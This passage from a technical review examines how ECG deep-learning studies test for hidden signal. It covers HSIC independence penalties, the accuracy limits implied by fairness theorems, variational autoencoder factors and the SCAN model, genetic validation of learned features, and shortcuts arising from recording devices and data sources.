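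Nobody can try every function. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), from Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, in effect adds up squared covariances over a large family of smooth functions. The calculation only requires comparing recordings in pairs. If fᵢ and fⱼ are the known features of recordings i and j, their similarity is

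Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖fᵢ − fⱼ‖² / σ²)

This is 1 for identical recordings and close to 0 for very different ones. A second table, L, contains the same similarities for the learned features g. With n recordings,

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

The matrix H subtracts the row and column averages from a table of similarities. The trace sums the products of matching entries in the two centred tables. HSIC is therefore high if recordings with similar known features also have similar learned features.

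Suppose there are four recordings, A and B with a slow heart rate and C and D with a fast one, and similarity is 1 within a pair and 0 between pairs. After centring, the entries of the similarity matrix are +½ and −½. If the learned features also group A with B and C with D, all 16 products of corresponding entries in the two matrices are +¼ and HSIC is 4/9, or 0.44. If they group A with C and B with D, eight products are +¼, eight are −¼, and HSIC is zero.

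The constant σ determines how close two recordings must be to count as similar. Beer and colleagues set it to the median distance between recordings and kept updating it for the learned features because those features change during training.

### The training loss

The network minimises

loss = λ · HSIC(f, g) − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ)

where p(yᵢ) is the probability it gives to the correct label of recording i. The weight λ sets the price of dependence. At λ = 0 the network trains as usual. If λ is very large, the easiest solution is to make g the same for every recording, which is perfectly independent of f and perfectly useless. Beer and colleagues used λ = 500.

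The team also gave the known features directly to the network's last layer, alongside the learned ones, so that the network did not need to rebuild them. Without this step, they could not get both reasonable accuracy and sufficient independence.

A drawback is that the full network can now score well using f alone, so the team ran two further checks on g. First, they trained a separate network to predict the known features from the learned ones. An average R² near zero suggests independence, and they ran the same test on a network trained with λ = 0 for comparison. Second, they trained a small three-layer network to predict the label from g alone, using recordings not used to train g.

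### The atrial fibrillation experiment

The recordings came from the 2017 PhysioNet Challenge, a public competition to classify single-lead ECGs as normal, atrial fibrillation, other or noisy. Beer and colleagues simplified the task to classifying whether a recording shows atrial fibrillation.

Their 15 known features fell into two sets. One described the RR intervals, using measures such as their median, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and multiscale entropy (irregularity over several time spans). The other described the stretch of signal where a P wave should appear, using its maximum, standard deviation and energy. The team trained the network with no penalty, with a penalty for each set alone, and with a penalty for both.

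The table compares the known features with what the network learned while avoiding them. Chance is 50%, with cases and non-cases weighted equally.

| Features to avoid | Accuracy of those features alone | Accuracy of the learned features alone |
|---|---|---|
| RR intervals | about 94% | 57% |
| P wave | about 87% | 58% |
| Both | 95.5% | 52% |

When the network was trained to avoid both sets of known measurements, the features it learned were almost useless. Beer and colleagues conclude that networks trained to detect atrial fibrillation are probably learning features that are already known. Their conclusion fits the Brazilian comparison, in which adding engineered features to a network did not improve its detection of rhythm and conduction abnormalities.

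The team then used class activation maps to see what each restricted network responded to. These maps multiply the outputs of the last filtering layer at each moment by the weights the final layer gives them. The team aligned the maps on the R peaks, rescaled them from 0 to 1 and averaged them over the test set.

When the network was trained to avoid the RR features, its activity peaked between about 300 and 100 ms before the R peak, which is where the P wave should be. When it was trained to avoid the P-wave features, the activity moved towards the R peak. The team interprets this as a shift to using rhythm, since the R peaks mark the intervals between beats.

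The first map demonstrates well that a restricted network can point to a feature left out of the penalty. The second is less convincing because a peak at the R wave could reflect the wave's shape or its timing, as with the heat maps for atrial fibrillation. Beer acknowledges that the maps mainly suit local features of shape, and that an expert still has to turn a highlighted region into a measurement. In this experiment the experts knew the answer in advance, because the team deliberately chose a well-understood task to test whether the method worked.

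### Why the accuracy had to fall

The 52% looks like strong evidence that nothing else was there to find. Most of the fall, however, follows from demanding independence at all.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a limit on the accuracy of predictions that must be independent of a group attribute such as sex or race. If the outcome is more common in one of two groups, the error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference in prevalence.

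The same theorem applies if the groups are "the known features indicate atrial fibrillation" and "they do not". Suppose that half of the recordings show atrial fibrillation and that the known features are right for a share a of them, with equally many errors of each kind. Atrial fibrillation then has a frequency of a in the first group and 1 − a in the second. The two error rates must add up to at least 2a − 1, and since the groups are the same size, the overall error is at least a − ½. So any prediction from independent learned features has

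accuracy ≤ 1.5 − a

With a = 0.955, the ceiling is 54.5%. Learned features that were independent of the 15 known ones could not have scored higher on their own, even if the waveform contained a strong new sign of atrial fibrillation. For the RR features, the ceiling is about 56%, slightly below the 57% that the team measured. Chance, uneven errors or a little remaining dependence could explain the difference. For the P-wave features, the ceiling is about 63%.

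The P-wave result shows the problem most clearly. That network could still use rhythm, which alone identifies atrial fibrillation with about 94% accuracy, yet its learned features scored 58%. Irregular intervals and missing P waves occur in the same patients, so a feature that tracks one is statistically related to the other, and the penalty suppressed both. A near-chance score is therefore poor evidence that no hidden signal exists, because the method can lose a signal as strong as rhythm.

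Testing g alone is also the wrong comparison for the question of hidden signal, which is what g adds to f. When g and f are independent,

I(Y; g | f) = I(Y, f; g) ≥ I(Y; g)

so the learned features can add more in combination than they contain alone. For instance, a notch might raise the risk in people with slow heart rates and lower it equally in people with fast ones. By itself it would predict nothing.

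The full network with both penalties, which had the known and learned features, reached 92.1%. A small network reached 95.5% with the known features alone, so the full network was not using all the information in its inputs, possibly because its last layer was linear, whereas the small network could combine the known features more flexibly. The comparison provides no evidence that g helped, but it does not isolate the effect of g because the networks also differed in how they combined features.

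### From atrial fibrillation to age and death

The people who labelled the recordings looked for irregular RR intervals and absent P waves, which the 15 features measure, so a new feature could add almost no information about the label. The result is therefore little evidence about predicting age, LVEF or mortality, which no ECG measurement defines.

The method may work better on outcomes such as age or death. If the known measurements predict death with an accuracy of 70%, features independent of them can reach at most 80%, instead of 54.5%, which leaves room to detect a real discovery. An experiment on either outcome, with a full measurement table and several hundred thousand recordings, would be much more informative than the one on atrial fibrillation.

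Overlap between new features and the known measurements would still be a problem. If a slurred QRS complex predicted death and was more common when the complex was wide, a learned feature that detected slurring would correlate with QRS duration and be penalised. The network would have to measure how slurred a complex is compared with others of the same width, which is harder to learn and to recognise in an activation map.

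*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) reports this kind of damage in language models. It studied methods that train a classifier to detect an unwanted concept and then remove whatever the classifier uses. As the concept and the task became more correlated, one such method removed more of the useful features, until the model was guessing at random. The paper's proofs do not directly cover HSIC, which needs no such classifier, but the concept and the task are correlated there too.

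A milder penalty would require independence only among people with the same outcome. For atrial fibrillation, the learned features would have to be unrelated to the known ones among patients with the condition and, separately, among people without it. Rhythm and P waves could then both remain useful. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, compared the two requirements on data about people. On one dataset, full independence from a demographic attribute reduced the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71, while independence within each outcome left it at 0.89. The milder penalty would still discourage a network from learning a sign that worsens with disease severity if a known sign does too, because the two are correlated among the patients.

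### Dependence that remains

The penalty can also remove too little. With suitable similarity functions and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only when the variables are independent. But training uses an estimate from a small batch of recordings, and the estimate's error shrinks only with the square root of the batch size.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that HSIC also relies on the dependence being smooth. Under HSIC, a learned feature that flipped between high and low with every small step in heart rate would seem almost unrelated to heart rate. Their method uses HSIC in many small rounds to remove attributes such as gender from language models. They show that a suitable classifier can still partly recover such attributes after earlier methods. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) had reported the same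 problem with its method, which hid gender well from classifiers that used the same similarity function as the removal step, but not from other nonlinear classifiers.

None of the methods that Parikh and colleagues tested reached exact independence. On chest X-rays, classifiers could initially predict the patient's sex from the learned features with an AUC of 0.98. After the strongest treatment, the AUC was still 0.62 to 0.64.

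The R² check used by Beer and colleagues would catch a large leak of the known features into the learned ones but could miss a small one. The check averages R² over the known features, so if the learned features explained 45% of the variation in one of 15 and none in the others, the average would be only 0.03. The result also depends on how well the checking network learns. Even if the learned features were independent of the six summaries of the RR intervals, they could still contain information about rhythm, because a network could find another way to summarize those intervals.

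A network trained to avoid the known measurements may still depend on them, which makes an old feature look new. The training may also remove too much information and hide a feature that is new. A single accuracy figure can't show which error has occurred.

### Putting both in one regression

A simpler check puts the known measurements and a candidate new one in the same model:

log odds of the outcome = b + β₁f₁ + … + βₘfₘ + γs

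Here s is the candidate, such as a measured notch or the network's own risk score. The coefficient γ describes how risk changes with s among people with the same known measurements. If γ is clearly different from zero and adding s improves predictions for new patients, s contributes something this model could not get from the known measurements.

This approach doesn't require s to be independent of the known measurements. If s has a correlation of 0.8 with one of them, that measurement leaves 36% of the variation in s unexplained, and the regression can use that part. The correlation increases the uncertainty of γ by a factor of about 1.7. Adding patients can offset this increase, but it would not raise the ceiling on independent features.

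The problems that distort comparisons between two models also affect regression. The candidate s may have a nonzero coefficient only because the regression assumes that the known measurements have linear effects, or because the software measures them badly. A shortcut would also pass both this test and the independence penalty.

The main limitation is that someone must supply s. Regression can test the slurring in lead aVL only because researchers first found it and expressed it as a number. The penalty is more useful for finding such features, because it can push a network towards unfamiliar parts of the waveform, while regression is better for testing what the network finds there.

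### Few later uses on ECGs

Researchers seem to have made little use of the method for discovery in ECGs. One university database lists three citations of the paper by Beer and colleagues. *TIBECG* (2026) is related, but it aims to protect privacy by limiting the demographic information in ECG waveforms that hospitals release.

Similar penalties are more common in fields other than ECG analysis, mostly to remove unwanted variation. *Stabilizing Subject Transfer in EEG Classification with Divergence Estimation* (2023) uses them on brain recordings so that a network trained on some people works on others. *Deconfounding Causal Inference through Two-Branch Framework with Early-Forking* (2025) uses HSIC to separate two sets of learned features in networks that recognise physical activities from sensor data.

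In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) tested whether several dependence penalties reduce shortcut learning. In one task, a network had to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays without relying on the patient's sex. The penalties helped when the shortcut was strongly correlated with the label in the training data, and the best results came from combining them with resampling that first weakened this correlation.

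## Compressing the heartbeat into a few readable factors

A variational autoencoder (VAE) can draw the features it has learned, unlike a network trained to avoid the known measurements. It learns to compress a heartbeat into a short list of numbers, called latent factors, and to redraw the heartbeat from them. Changing one number and redrawing the beat shows what that number represents. A simple prediction model can then use the factors as inputs, as it would use a table of measurements.

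### Encoder, factors and decoder

The encoder is a network that takes a beat, usually the median beat, and outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each factor i. During training, the VAE draws the factor's value at random from the bell curve that these two numbers describe:

zᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢε

where ε is a random number from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The decoder, a second network, turns the values z back into a beat. Training adjusts both networks to minimise

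loss = reconstruction error + β Σᵢ KLᵢ

KLᵢ = ½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²)

The reconstruction error is the gap between the original and redrawn voltages. KLᵢ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the factor's bell curve for this ECG is from the standard one. If μᵢ is 0 and σᵢ is 1, the divergence is zero and the factor gives the decoder only noise. If μᵢ is 2 and σᵢ is 0.1, the factor gives the decoder a fairly precise value, and the divergence is 3.8 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits of information). Burgess, Higgins and colleagues explain in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) that the average divergence is an upper limit on how much information about each input can reach the decoder.

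Random sampling keeps the factors smooth, so a small change in a factor produces a small change in the reconstructed beat. The decoder receives a slightly different value each time the same ECG is processed, so its errors are smallest when nearby values represent similar beats.

The weight β sets how heavily the VAE is penalized for the information its factors carry. Burgess and colleagues show its effect with pictures of a blob that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. The VAE spread these two properties over four factors when β was 1, but used only two factors when β was 150. Separating the underlying properties in this way is called disentanglement, and it makes factors easier to read. However, a high β makes the reconstruction less accurate, because less information reaches the decoder.

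To reduce this conflict, Burgess and colleagues replaced the penalty on the total divergence with a penalty on its distance from a target C, the capacity:

loss = reconstruction error + β |Σᵢ KLᵢ − C|

Training starts with C near zero and raises it gradually. In a test with white shapes on a black background, the model used its first 5 nats entirely for the shapes' position. Size followed at about 6 nats, and the reconstruction included shape type by 15 nats and rotation by 24. Position came first because drawing a shape in the wrong place gets many pixels wrong.

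Likewise, a model that compresses an ECG uses its capacity first for whatever accounts for the most voltage, whether or not it is related to disease.

### Reading a factor

To interpret a factor, researchers set every factor to zero, which gives a typical beat, then vary one factor and plot the resulting beats on top of each other. The 2019 paper *Generating an Explainable ECG Beat Space With Variational Auto-Encoders* was an early attempt to describe beats this way. Kuznetsov, Moskalenko and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Feature Generation in ECG Using a Variational Autoencoder*, compressed single-lead beats into 25 factors. Factor 14 changed the height of the P wave, factor 24 changed the T wave and factor 6 changed the QRS complex.

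Where a heat map would only highlight the T wave, such a drawing shows it becoming flatter or turning upside down. (Morphing also relies on an autoencoder, to keep the altered beats realistic.)

*Dynamic prediction of malignant ventricular arrhythmias using neural networks* (Kolk, Ruipérez-Campillo and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to 2,942 patients with implanted defibrillators. The VAE compressed the average beat in the six limb leads into 16 factors, and a survival model combined these with clinical information to predict dangerous ventricular rhythms. Its AUC was 0.738 when it received new ECGs over time, compared with 0.639 for a model limited to information from the time of implantation. Changes in the factors that shape the T wave mattered most to the predictions. A cardiologist can look at the redrawn T waves and judge whether the change makes sense.

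However, a factor does not always correspond to one property. A drawing may show the QRS complex widening while the T wave flattens, and the two changes need not have the same cause.

### Eighty factors for a heartbeat

Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, measured how much this readability reduces predictive accuracy. They had 1,169,387 ECGs from 189,542 patients of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and 2,202,555 from the telehealth network in Minas Gerais, Brazil. They calculated a median beat for each recording, lined the beats up on the R peak and kept 1.2 seconds from each of eight leads, which gives 3,840 voltages per ECG at 400 samples per second.

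The team trained VAEs with different capacities, each with room for 256 factors, and counted a factor as informative if its divergence exceeded 0.1 nats. They then trained a small neural network to estimate the age of Boston patients from each VAE's factors.

| Capacity (nats) | Informative factors | Reconstruction error (mV) | Correlation with the original | Age error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
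| 25 | 18 | 0.014 | 0.98 | 9.71 |
| 50 | 23 | 0.011 | 0.98 | 9.29 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 8.93 |
| 200 | 51 | 0.007 | 0.99 | 8.52 |
| 250, with the Brazilian ECGs | 80 | 0.006 | 1.00 | 8.38 |

With only 18 factors, the correlation between the redrawn and original beats was 0.98, but the redrawn beats missed some QRS peaks and details of the T wave's shape. Correlation can be high despite such errors because the tall QRS complex dominates it. The extra factors also reduced the age error by more than a year.

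The largest model's median error across recordings was 0.006 mV, which corresponds to 0.06 mm on standard ECG paper. Because this is a median, unusual beats may have much larger errors.

### What each step towards readability costs

Patlatzoglou and colleagues then compared how well six models estimated age, classified sex and predicted death within five years in the same Boston patients. They used half of the data for training and 40% for testing, and kept all of a patient's ECGs in the same group.

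| Input and model | Age error (years) | Sex, AUC | Death within five years, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-second ECG, residual network | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Median beat, residual network | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Reconstructed median beat, residual network | 8.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 80 factors, small neural network | 8.38 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 80 factors, linear model | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 80 factors, SCAN | 10.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

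The ages in the Boston data had a standard deviation of 16.4 years. If they followed a bell curve, guessing the average for everyone would give an error of about 13 years. The full network reduces that error by about 43%, and SCAN, the most readable model, reduces it by about 18%.

Replacing the ten-second ECG with its median beat removes most information about rhythm and every difference between beats. This barely affects predictions of age and sex, but lowers the AUC for mortality by 0.03. The loss is plausible, since irregular rhythms and occasional abnormal beats can be signs of serious disease.

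Replacing the median beat with its reconstruction removes only the detail that the VAE did not reproduce, yet the age error rises by 0.73 years and both AUCs fall by 0.03. Replacing the reconstructed beat with the 80 factors barely changes the results, as expected, because the decoder generates the reconstruction from those factors and so the two inputs contain the same information.

The largest loss comes from requiring a linear model. The small neural network can combine the factors in any way, but nobody can easily read how it does so. The linear model only adds them up:

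estimated age = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₈₀z₈₀

Here each weight corresponds to a change in the beat that a person can see. This restriction adds 1.66 years to the age error, about half of the total increase from the ten-second network to SCAN. It also lowers the mortality AUC by 0.05, out of a total drop of 0.15.

Patlatzoglou and colleagues attribute this loss to entanglement, meaning that the VAE did not separate the properties of the beat that matter for each task. Entanglement may explain part of the loss, but a linear model could also perform poorly with perfectly separated factors if both extremes of a factor are dangerous, as with the QT interval. A model with a separate curve for each factor, plus a few combinations of factors, might recover some of the loss and would still be fairly readable.

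Other researchers have tried to reduce entanglement by using the labels when training the VAE. *Explainable ECG analysis by explicit information disentanglement with VAEs* (van der Valk, Atsma and colleagues, 2025) divides the factors into a group tied to the diagnosis and a group for everything else. *Learning Sex-specific Latent Factors from Single-Lead ECG Signals Using a Variational Autoencoder* (Hernández, Madrid and colleagues) addresses the same problem for differences between men and women.

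### From an age to a heartbeat

A linear model can estimate age from a heartbeat's 80 factors, but it cannot recover those factors from an age, because countless combinations give the same age. The symbol-concept association network (SCAN) works in both directions. Higgins, Sonnerat and colleagues (2017) designed it to connect words with features that a VAE had learned from images.

In the ECG version, SCAN is a second VAE whose input is a label y, such as an age of 70. Its encoder produces a bell curve for each of the 80 ECG factors, and its decoder tries to recover the label from them. The loss has three parts:

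loss = error in the recovered label + β KL(label's factors, standard bell curve) + λ KL(ECG's factors, label's factors)

The last term ties the label to real heartbeats. It is small when the curves SCAN produces for a label cover the factor values of actual ECGs with that label. A factor's curve becomes narrow if the factor hardly varies among 70-year-olds, and stays close to the standard curve if the factor has nothing to do with age. The ECG decoder can then use SCAN's factors for a given age to draw a typical heartbeat for that age.

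As age increased, the drawings showed a leftward shift of the electrical axis, longer PR and QT intervals, and a wider but lower QRS complex. For men, they showed larger R and S waves in the front chest leads and taller T waves. For a higher risk of death, they showed wide QRS complexes, flat or inverted T waves, abnormal Q waves and disappearing P waves.

Cardiologists already know these signs, which is reassuring about the method but means the drawings give little evidence of hidden signal. The drawing for mortality is also hard to interpret because it shows several of the same changes as the drawing for age, and older people are more likely to die. Patlatzoglou and colleagues trained SCAN on one label at a time, but they note that training it on several together would let researchers study how the labels are related.

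SCAN predicts worse than the linear model even though its decoder can represent nonlinear relationships. It has to keep its factors close to those of typical ECGs for each label. People of the same age have very different hearts and chests, so the average 70-year-old's heartbeat is a poor basis for predicting one person's age.

### Why earlier studies found almost no cost

Earlier work had suggested that models could be made readable with little loss of performance. Van de Leur, Bos and colleagues (2022), in *Improving explainability of deep neural network-based electrocardiogram interpretation using variational auto-encoders*, trained a VAE on 1.1 million ECGs and called its 21 useful factors the FactorECG. They then compared models built on these factors to full networks.

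| Task | FactorECG, AUC | Full network, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ECG diagnoses | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Low LVEF | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Death within a year | 0.76 | 0.75 |

van de Leur and colleagues describe the performance as similar and recommend explainable models for future work. *ECG Latent Feature Extraction with Autoencoders for Downstream Prediction Tasks*, a 2025 paper that tests three kinds of autoencoder, has a comparably small gap, with an AUC of 0.901 for decision trees that used autoencoder features and 0.909 for a convolutional network.

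The FactorECG comparison did not include two sources of performance loss that appeared in Boston. The full networks also received median beats, so switching to factors removed no rhythm information. For low LVEF and mortality, ensembles of decision trees combined the factors, so the models did not have to be linear. In the closest Boston comparison, the AUC for mortality fell from 0.84 with the median-beat network to 0.81 with the small neural network on factors.

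The mortality result also suggests that the full network was weak, because it scored slightly lower than factors calculated from the same median beat. A better-trained network might have outperformed those factors.

For the standard diagnoses, the difference between 0.94 and 0.96 means the network makes a third fewer ranking errors. The factor model did worst on enlarged heart muscle and low QRS voltage. Both diagnoses depend on the height of the R wave, which the VAE did not always reproduce correctly.

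The result for low LVEF is the best evidence that factors can perform nearly as well as a full network. It also fits the Stanford study, in which a large measurement table came within 0.02 of the network. Patlatzoglou and colleagues did not test LVEF, so the performance loss they found with readable factors for age, sex and mortality may not apply to it. The loss probably depends on the outcome, and studies that compare a flexible factor model with a median-beat network will understate it.

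### The part that the autoencoder leaves out

The most puzzling result from Boston is that predictions from a nearly perfect copy of the beat are less accurate than predictions from the original. The difference between the two averages a few thousandths of a millivolt, yet removing it reduces accuracy for mortality as much as removing all the rhythm information does.

Patlatzoglou and colleagues tested whether the drop in performance occurred only because the network was unfamiliar with reconstructed beats. When they gave reconstructed beats to the network trained on original median beats, its performance fell by 9.15% on average. Unfamiliar input accounted for some of that fall, since a network of the same design that was both trained and tested on reconstructed beats was only 5.19% worse than the original network. Unfamiliarity can't explain the remaining loss, so what the reconstruction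 leaves out must contain something that helps with prediction.

(These percentages average the age error with the two AUCs, so they are hard to interpret on their own. A fall in AUC from 0.84 to 0.81 is a loss of 3.6%, but it is 9% of the network's advantage over chance.)

The network trained on reconstructed beats was also more stable. Its predictions from the original and reconstructed versions of the same beats had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.85 for the network trained on original beats. So although the network trained on original beats was more accurate, it depended strongly on details too small to affect the overall shape of the beat.

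A small average error can hide a medically interesting detail. Suppose one lead shows a triangular notch in the QRS complex, 0.1 mV deep and 20 ms wide. A cardiologist could see it on paper, where it would be a millimetre deep. If the VAE left it out, the average error over eight leads and 1.2 seconds would rise by about 0.0001 mV, less than 2% of the total. Training therefore barely penalises the VAE for omitting such a notch, unless many patients have one.

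The residue could equally contain things unrelated to the heart's own signal that a model could use as shortcuts. Patlatzoglou and colleagues name pacing spikes, the sharp marks left by an implanted pacemaker, and faint high-frequency components that often come from muscle activity.

Taking the median reduces muscle noise but does not eliminate it. If the noise varies independently from beat to beat, the median of ten beats still contains about 40% of it. Noise of 0.02 mV would fall to 0.008 mV, about the size of the VAE's entire error. If older or sicker patients tremble more during the recording, a network could use the leftover noise to estimate their age or risk.

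The loss may also be concentrated in a minority of patients. The first FactorECG model redrew most beats well, with an average correlation of 0.90, but this fell to between 0.62 and 0.70 for ECGs with a suspected ST-elevation heart attack or a fast rhythm from the ventricles. The Boston model is much more accurate overall, but it also discards rare patterns. If it redraws a few very abnormal beats badly, the fall in accuracy could come from large errors in those patients rather than a tiny loss of signal in everyone.

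Patlatzoglou and colleagues leave open whether the residue is clinically meaningful. Researchers could narrow down the explanations by repeating the comparison without patients who have pacemakers, comparing clean recordings with noisy ones, and checking whether the loss is greatest in patients whose beats the VAE reconstructs least accurately.

### Factors that run in the genes

Researchers can use genetics to test whether a learned feature reflects the body or the recording. A genome-wide association study checks millions of common DNA variants, one at a time, for a statistical link to a trait. Researchers then group variants that are linked to the trait and lie close together into a stretch of the genome called a locus.

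Sieliwonczyk, Sau and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised feature extraction using deep learning empowers discovery of genetic determinants*, trained a VAE with 20 factors on about a million median beats from the same Boston hospital. Its reconstructions of UK Biobank ECGs had an average correlation of 0.95 with the originals. The team then ran a genetic study of each factor and of 11 standard measurements in 31,118 UK Biobank participants.

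Some factors resemble a familiar measurement. Factor 9 had a correlation of 0.78 with the QT interval, and factor 1 had one of 0.77 with the PQ interval (another name for the PR interval). But 13 of the 20 factors had no correlation above 0.3 with any of the 11 standard measurements. The paper concludes that most factors capture information that traditional features do not represent. However, the standard measurements included no wave amplitudes, so even a factor for the height of the R wave could count as new.

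The factors were linked to 65 loci and the standard measurements to 51. The two sets shared 38 loci, so the factors added 27 and missed 13.

All but one of the 65 added loci had already appeared in earlier genetic studies of the ECG, many of which had more participants. The factors detected known genetic effects more efficiently, which is good evidence that they measure something real. To look for new loci, the team relaxed its statistical threshold, found 46 candidates and tested them in another 18,987 participants. Six passed, compared with about one expected by chance. Two of the six were also linked to the standard measurements at the relaxed threshold.

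These results make it unlikely that the factors are merely recording artefacts. People's DNA does not determine which ECG machine a clinic uses or how a technician filters the signal, so such an artefact would add random variation to a factor and make genetic links harder to find. The team also adjusted for each participant's assessment centre. The genes near the linked loci are unusually active in heart tissue, and they include well-known genes for the heart's ion channels, the pores that carry its electrical currents.

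As a negative control, Sieliwonczyk and colleagues tested whether the factors shared genetic influences with age. Age is not inherited, so strong overlap would have suggested a flaw in the analysis. Only two of the 20 factors had a genetic correlation above 0.3 with age, whereas all 220 pairings of a factor with a standard measurement exceeded that level.

But a heritable factor may not come entirely from the heart. Common genetic variants explained 3% to 20% of the variation in each factor, and disease, lifestyle, electrode placement and noise could contribute to the rest. Body shape could also make a factor heritable, because it is partly inherited and affects how the heart's voltage reaches the skin. Sieliwonczyk and colleagues adjusted for height and body mass index, which reduces this problem but does not account for chest shape.

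*Deep representation learning of electrocardiogram reveals biological insights in cardiac phenotypes* (Yeung, van de Leur and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study, without that adjustment, of about 41,000 UK Biobank participants. The researchers adapted the FactorECG model and found 164 loci, of which earlier studies had linked 34 to height and 19 to waist measurements. Some genes at these loci may affect both the heart and the rest of the body, but others may affect the ECG only by changing the distance between the heart and the electrodes.

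Their study also shows that even details with little effect on the voltage can reflect a person's biology. Of the model's 32 factors, 11 barely varied between people and contributed very little to the drawings, yet 73 of the 164 loci came from them. Four of these 11 were also associated with death from cardiovascular disease, although only 187 participants died of it.

It is less clear whether those 11 factors contain anything the others lack. The encoder computes each mean μᵢ from the whole ECG, even when that mean barely varies between ECGs, and Yeung and colleagues rescaled every factor to the same spread before the genetic analysis. A nearly unused factor could therefore repeat information from the main factors. The 11 factors were still correlated with others, and the study had no separate group of participants to confirm its loci.

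Neither genetic study examined what a VAE discards. Researchers could do so by running a genetic study on the difference between the predictions of two networks, one trained on median beats and the other on the VAE's reconstructions of those beats. If that difference were heritable after adjustment for body shape, the recording equipment would be unlikely to explain the accuracy lost in Boston.

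## Shortcuts that look like hidden signal

Even a heritable feature, such as body shape, can be a shortcut. A network could use body shape to guess who has narrowed coronary arteries without detecting any effect of the narrowing, and this could raise its AUC just as hidden signal does.

A shortcut can also involve a familiar measurement. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* gives the example of a training set in which most ECGs with atrial fibrillation have a similar heart rate. A network might then learn to recognise that heart rate instead of the irregular rhythm and missing P waves.

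### How shortcuts get into ECG data

Some shortcuts come from treatment, because doctors treat people they already believe to be ill. A network trained to detect heart disease could learn to rely on pacemaker spikes, which would identify only patients whose doctors had already found a problem. Drugs also change the ECG, though more subtly. *Noninvasive assessment of dofetilide plasma concentration* describes a network that estimates the blood level of dofetilide, a drug for atrial fibrillation, from the ECG. A network trained to predict atrial fibrillation could use the same changes.

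A network can also infer the label from recording conditions, as in the toy example of the hospital with two ECG machines. *Electrocardiogram-based mortality prediction in patients with COVID-19 using machine learning* used ECGs from several hospitals, recorded on different machines with different filter settings. The researchers warn that this may have biased their network, although they normalised each hospital's data to reduce the problem.

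Electrode position is another possible cue. Rjoob, Bond and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Deep Learning–Based Detection of Misplaced Chest Electrodes During Electrocardiogram Recording*, trained networks to recognise misplaced chest electrodes. If hurried emergency staff misplace electrodes more often, a network could learn to use the error as a sign that the recording came from an emergency patient.

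Using a single machine doesn't fully solve this. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, a study of an imaging method that combines light and sound, points out that sensors wear out and software changes. If researchers record patients first and healthy volunteers later, a network can use those changes to separate the groups.

Age, sex, ethnicity and body size also affect the ECG, so a model can use signs of these traits to predict a disease that is more common in one group of patients.

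Finally, labels often exist only for patients whom a doctor sent for a test. For example, doctors often order the ultrasound that measures LVEF because a patient has symptoms. If researchers count everyone without an ultrasound as healthy, a network can learn which patients doctors tend to send for one.

The comparison group also affects the score. Suppose a network ranks patients with a narrowed aortic valve above healthy people 98% of the time, but above patients with other heart diseases only 70% of the time. Its AUC is 0.98 if all the non-cases are healthy and 0.84 if half of them have another heart disease. *Spectrum bias in algorithms derived by artificial intelligence* examines this effect in Mayo Clinic patients by training two models to detect the valve condition on different groups.

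### Networks can identify where an ECG came from

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, combined 103,438 ECGs from five public sources in China, the United States and Europe. They trained a residual network to identify the source of each recording from the trace and the patient's age and sex. It was right 96.9% of the time, whereas always guessing the largest source would have been right 42.4% of the time. A network that received only the diagnoses reached 62.5%, so differences in disease explain only part of the result.

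Some of the cues may have been trivial. The team padded short recordings with zeros to reach about 16 seconds, so the network could detect each recording's original length, and the typical length differed between some sources.

In 2026, Mørch-Pedersen, Nørregaard and Graff reported a similar experiment with 70,075 ECGs from four Danish cohorts and UK Biobank. Their network identified which cohort an ECG came from with 93.4% accuracy. Its F1 score, which depends less on the largest cohorts, was 77.1%. The team could not attribute this to the ECG device, the software, or the participants' age, sex and illnesses. Researchers can only adjust for differences they have identified, so whatever the network detected is hard to correct for.

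They also tested when pooling cohorts distorts a prediction. Pooling caused no bias in predicting sex, which is easy to detect from an ECG, or outcomes that were equally common in every cohort. Bias appeared only when the outcome was both hard to predict, as diabetes was, and more common in some cohorts than in others. Many outcomes that might reveal hidden signal are also hard to predict, so this bias is more likely to affect them than to affect standard diagnoses.

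Foundation models differ greatly in how strongly their features reflect which dataset an ECG came from. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026) grouped ECGs from Germany, Brazil, the United States and China by the similarity of their learned features, without using labels, and compared the groups with the original datasets. On a scale where 0 is a chance match and 1 is a perfect one, ECG-JEPA scored 0.98 to 1.00, ECG-FM 0.20 to 0.31 and ECGFounder 0.03 to 0.12. ECG-JEPA's features were also much worse than ECGFounder's for detecting atrial fibrillation. However, some of the models had seen some of these datasets during pretraining, which could affect the comparison.

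Matching patients by age and sex does not remove the differences between datasets. In *The Necessity of Multiple Data Sources for ECG-Based Machine Learning Models*, Plagwitz, Vogelsang and colleagues matched patients this way across three public datasets and rescaled every ECG to the same maximum voltage, but the recordings still clustered by dataset.

### Detecting the device and relying on it

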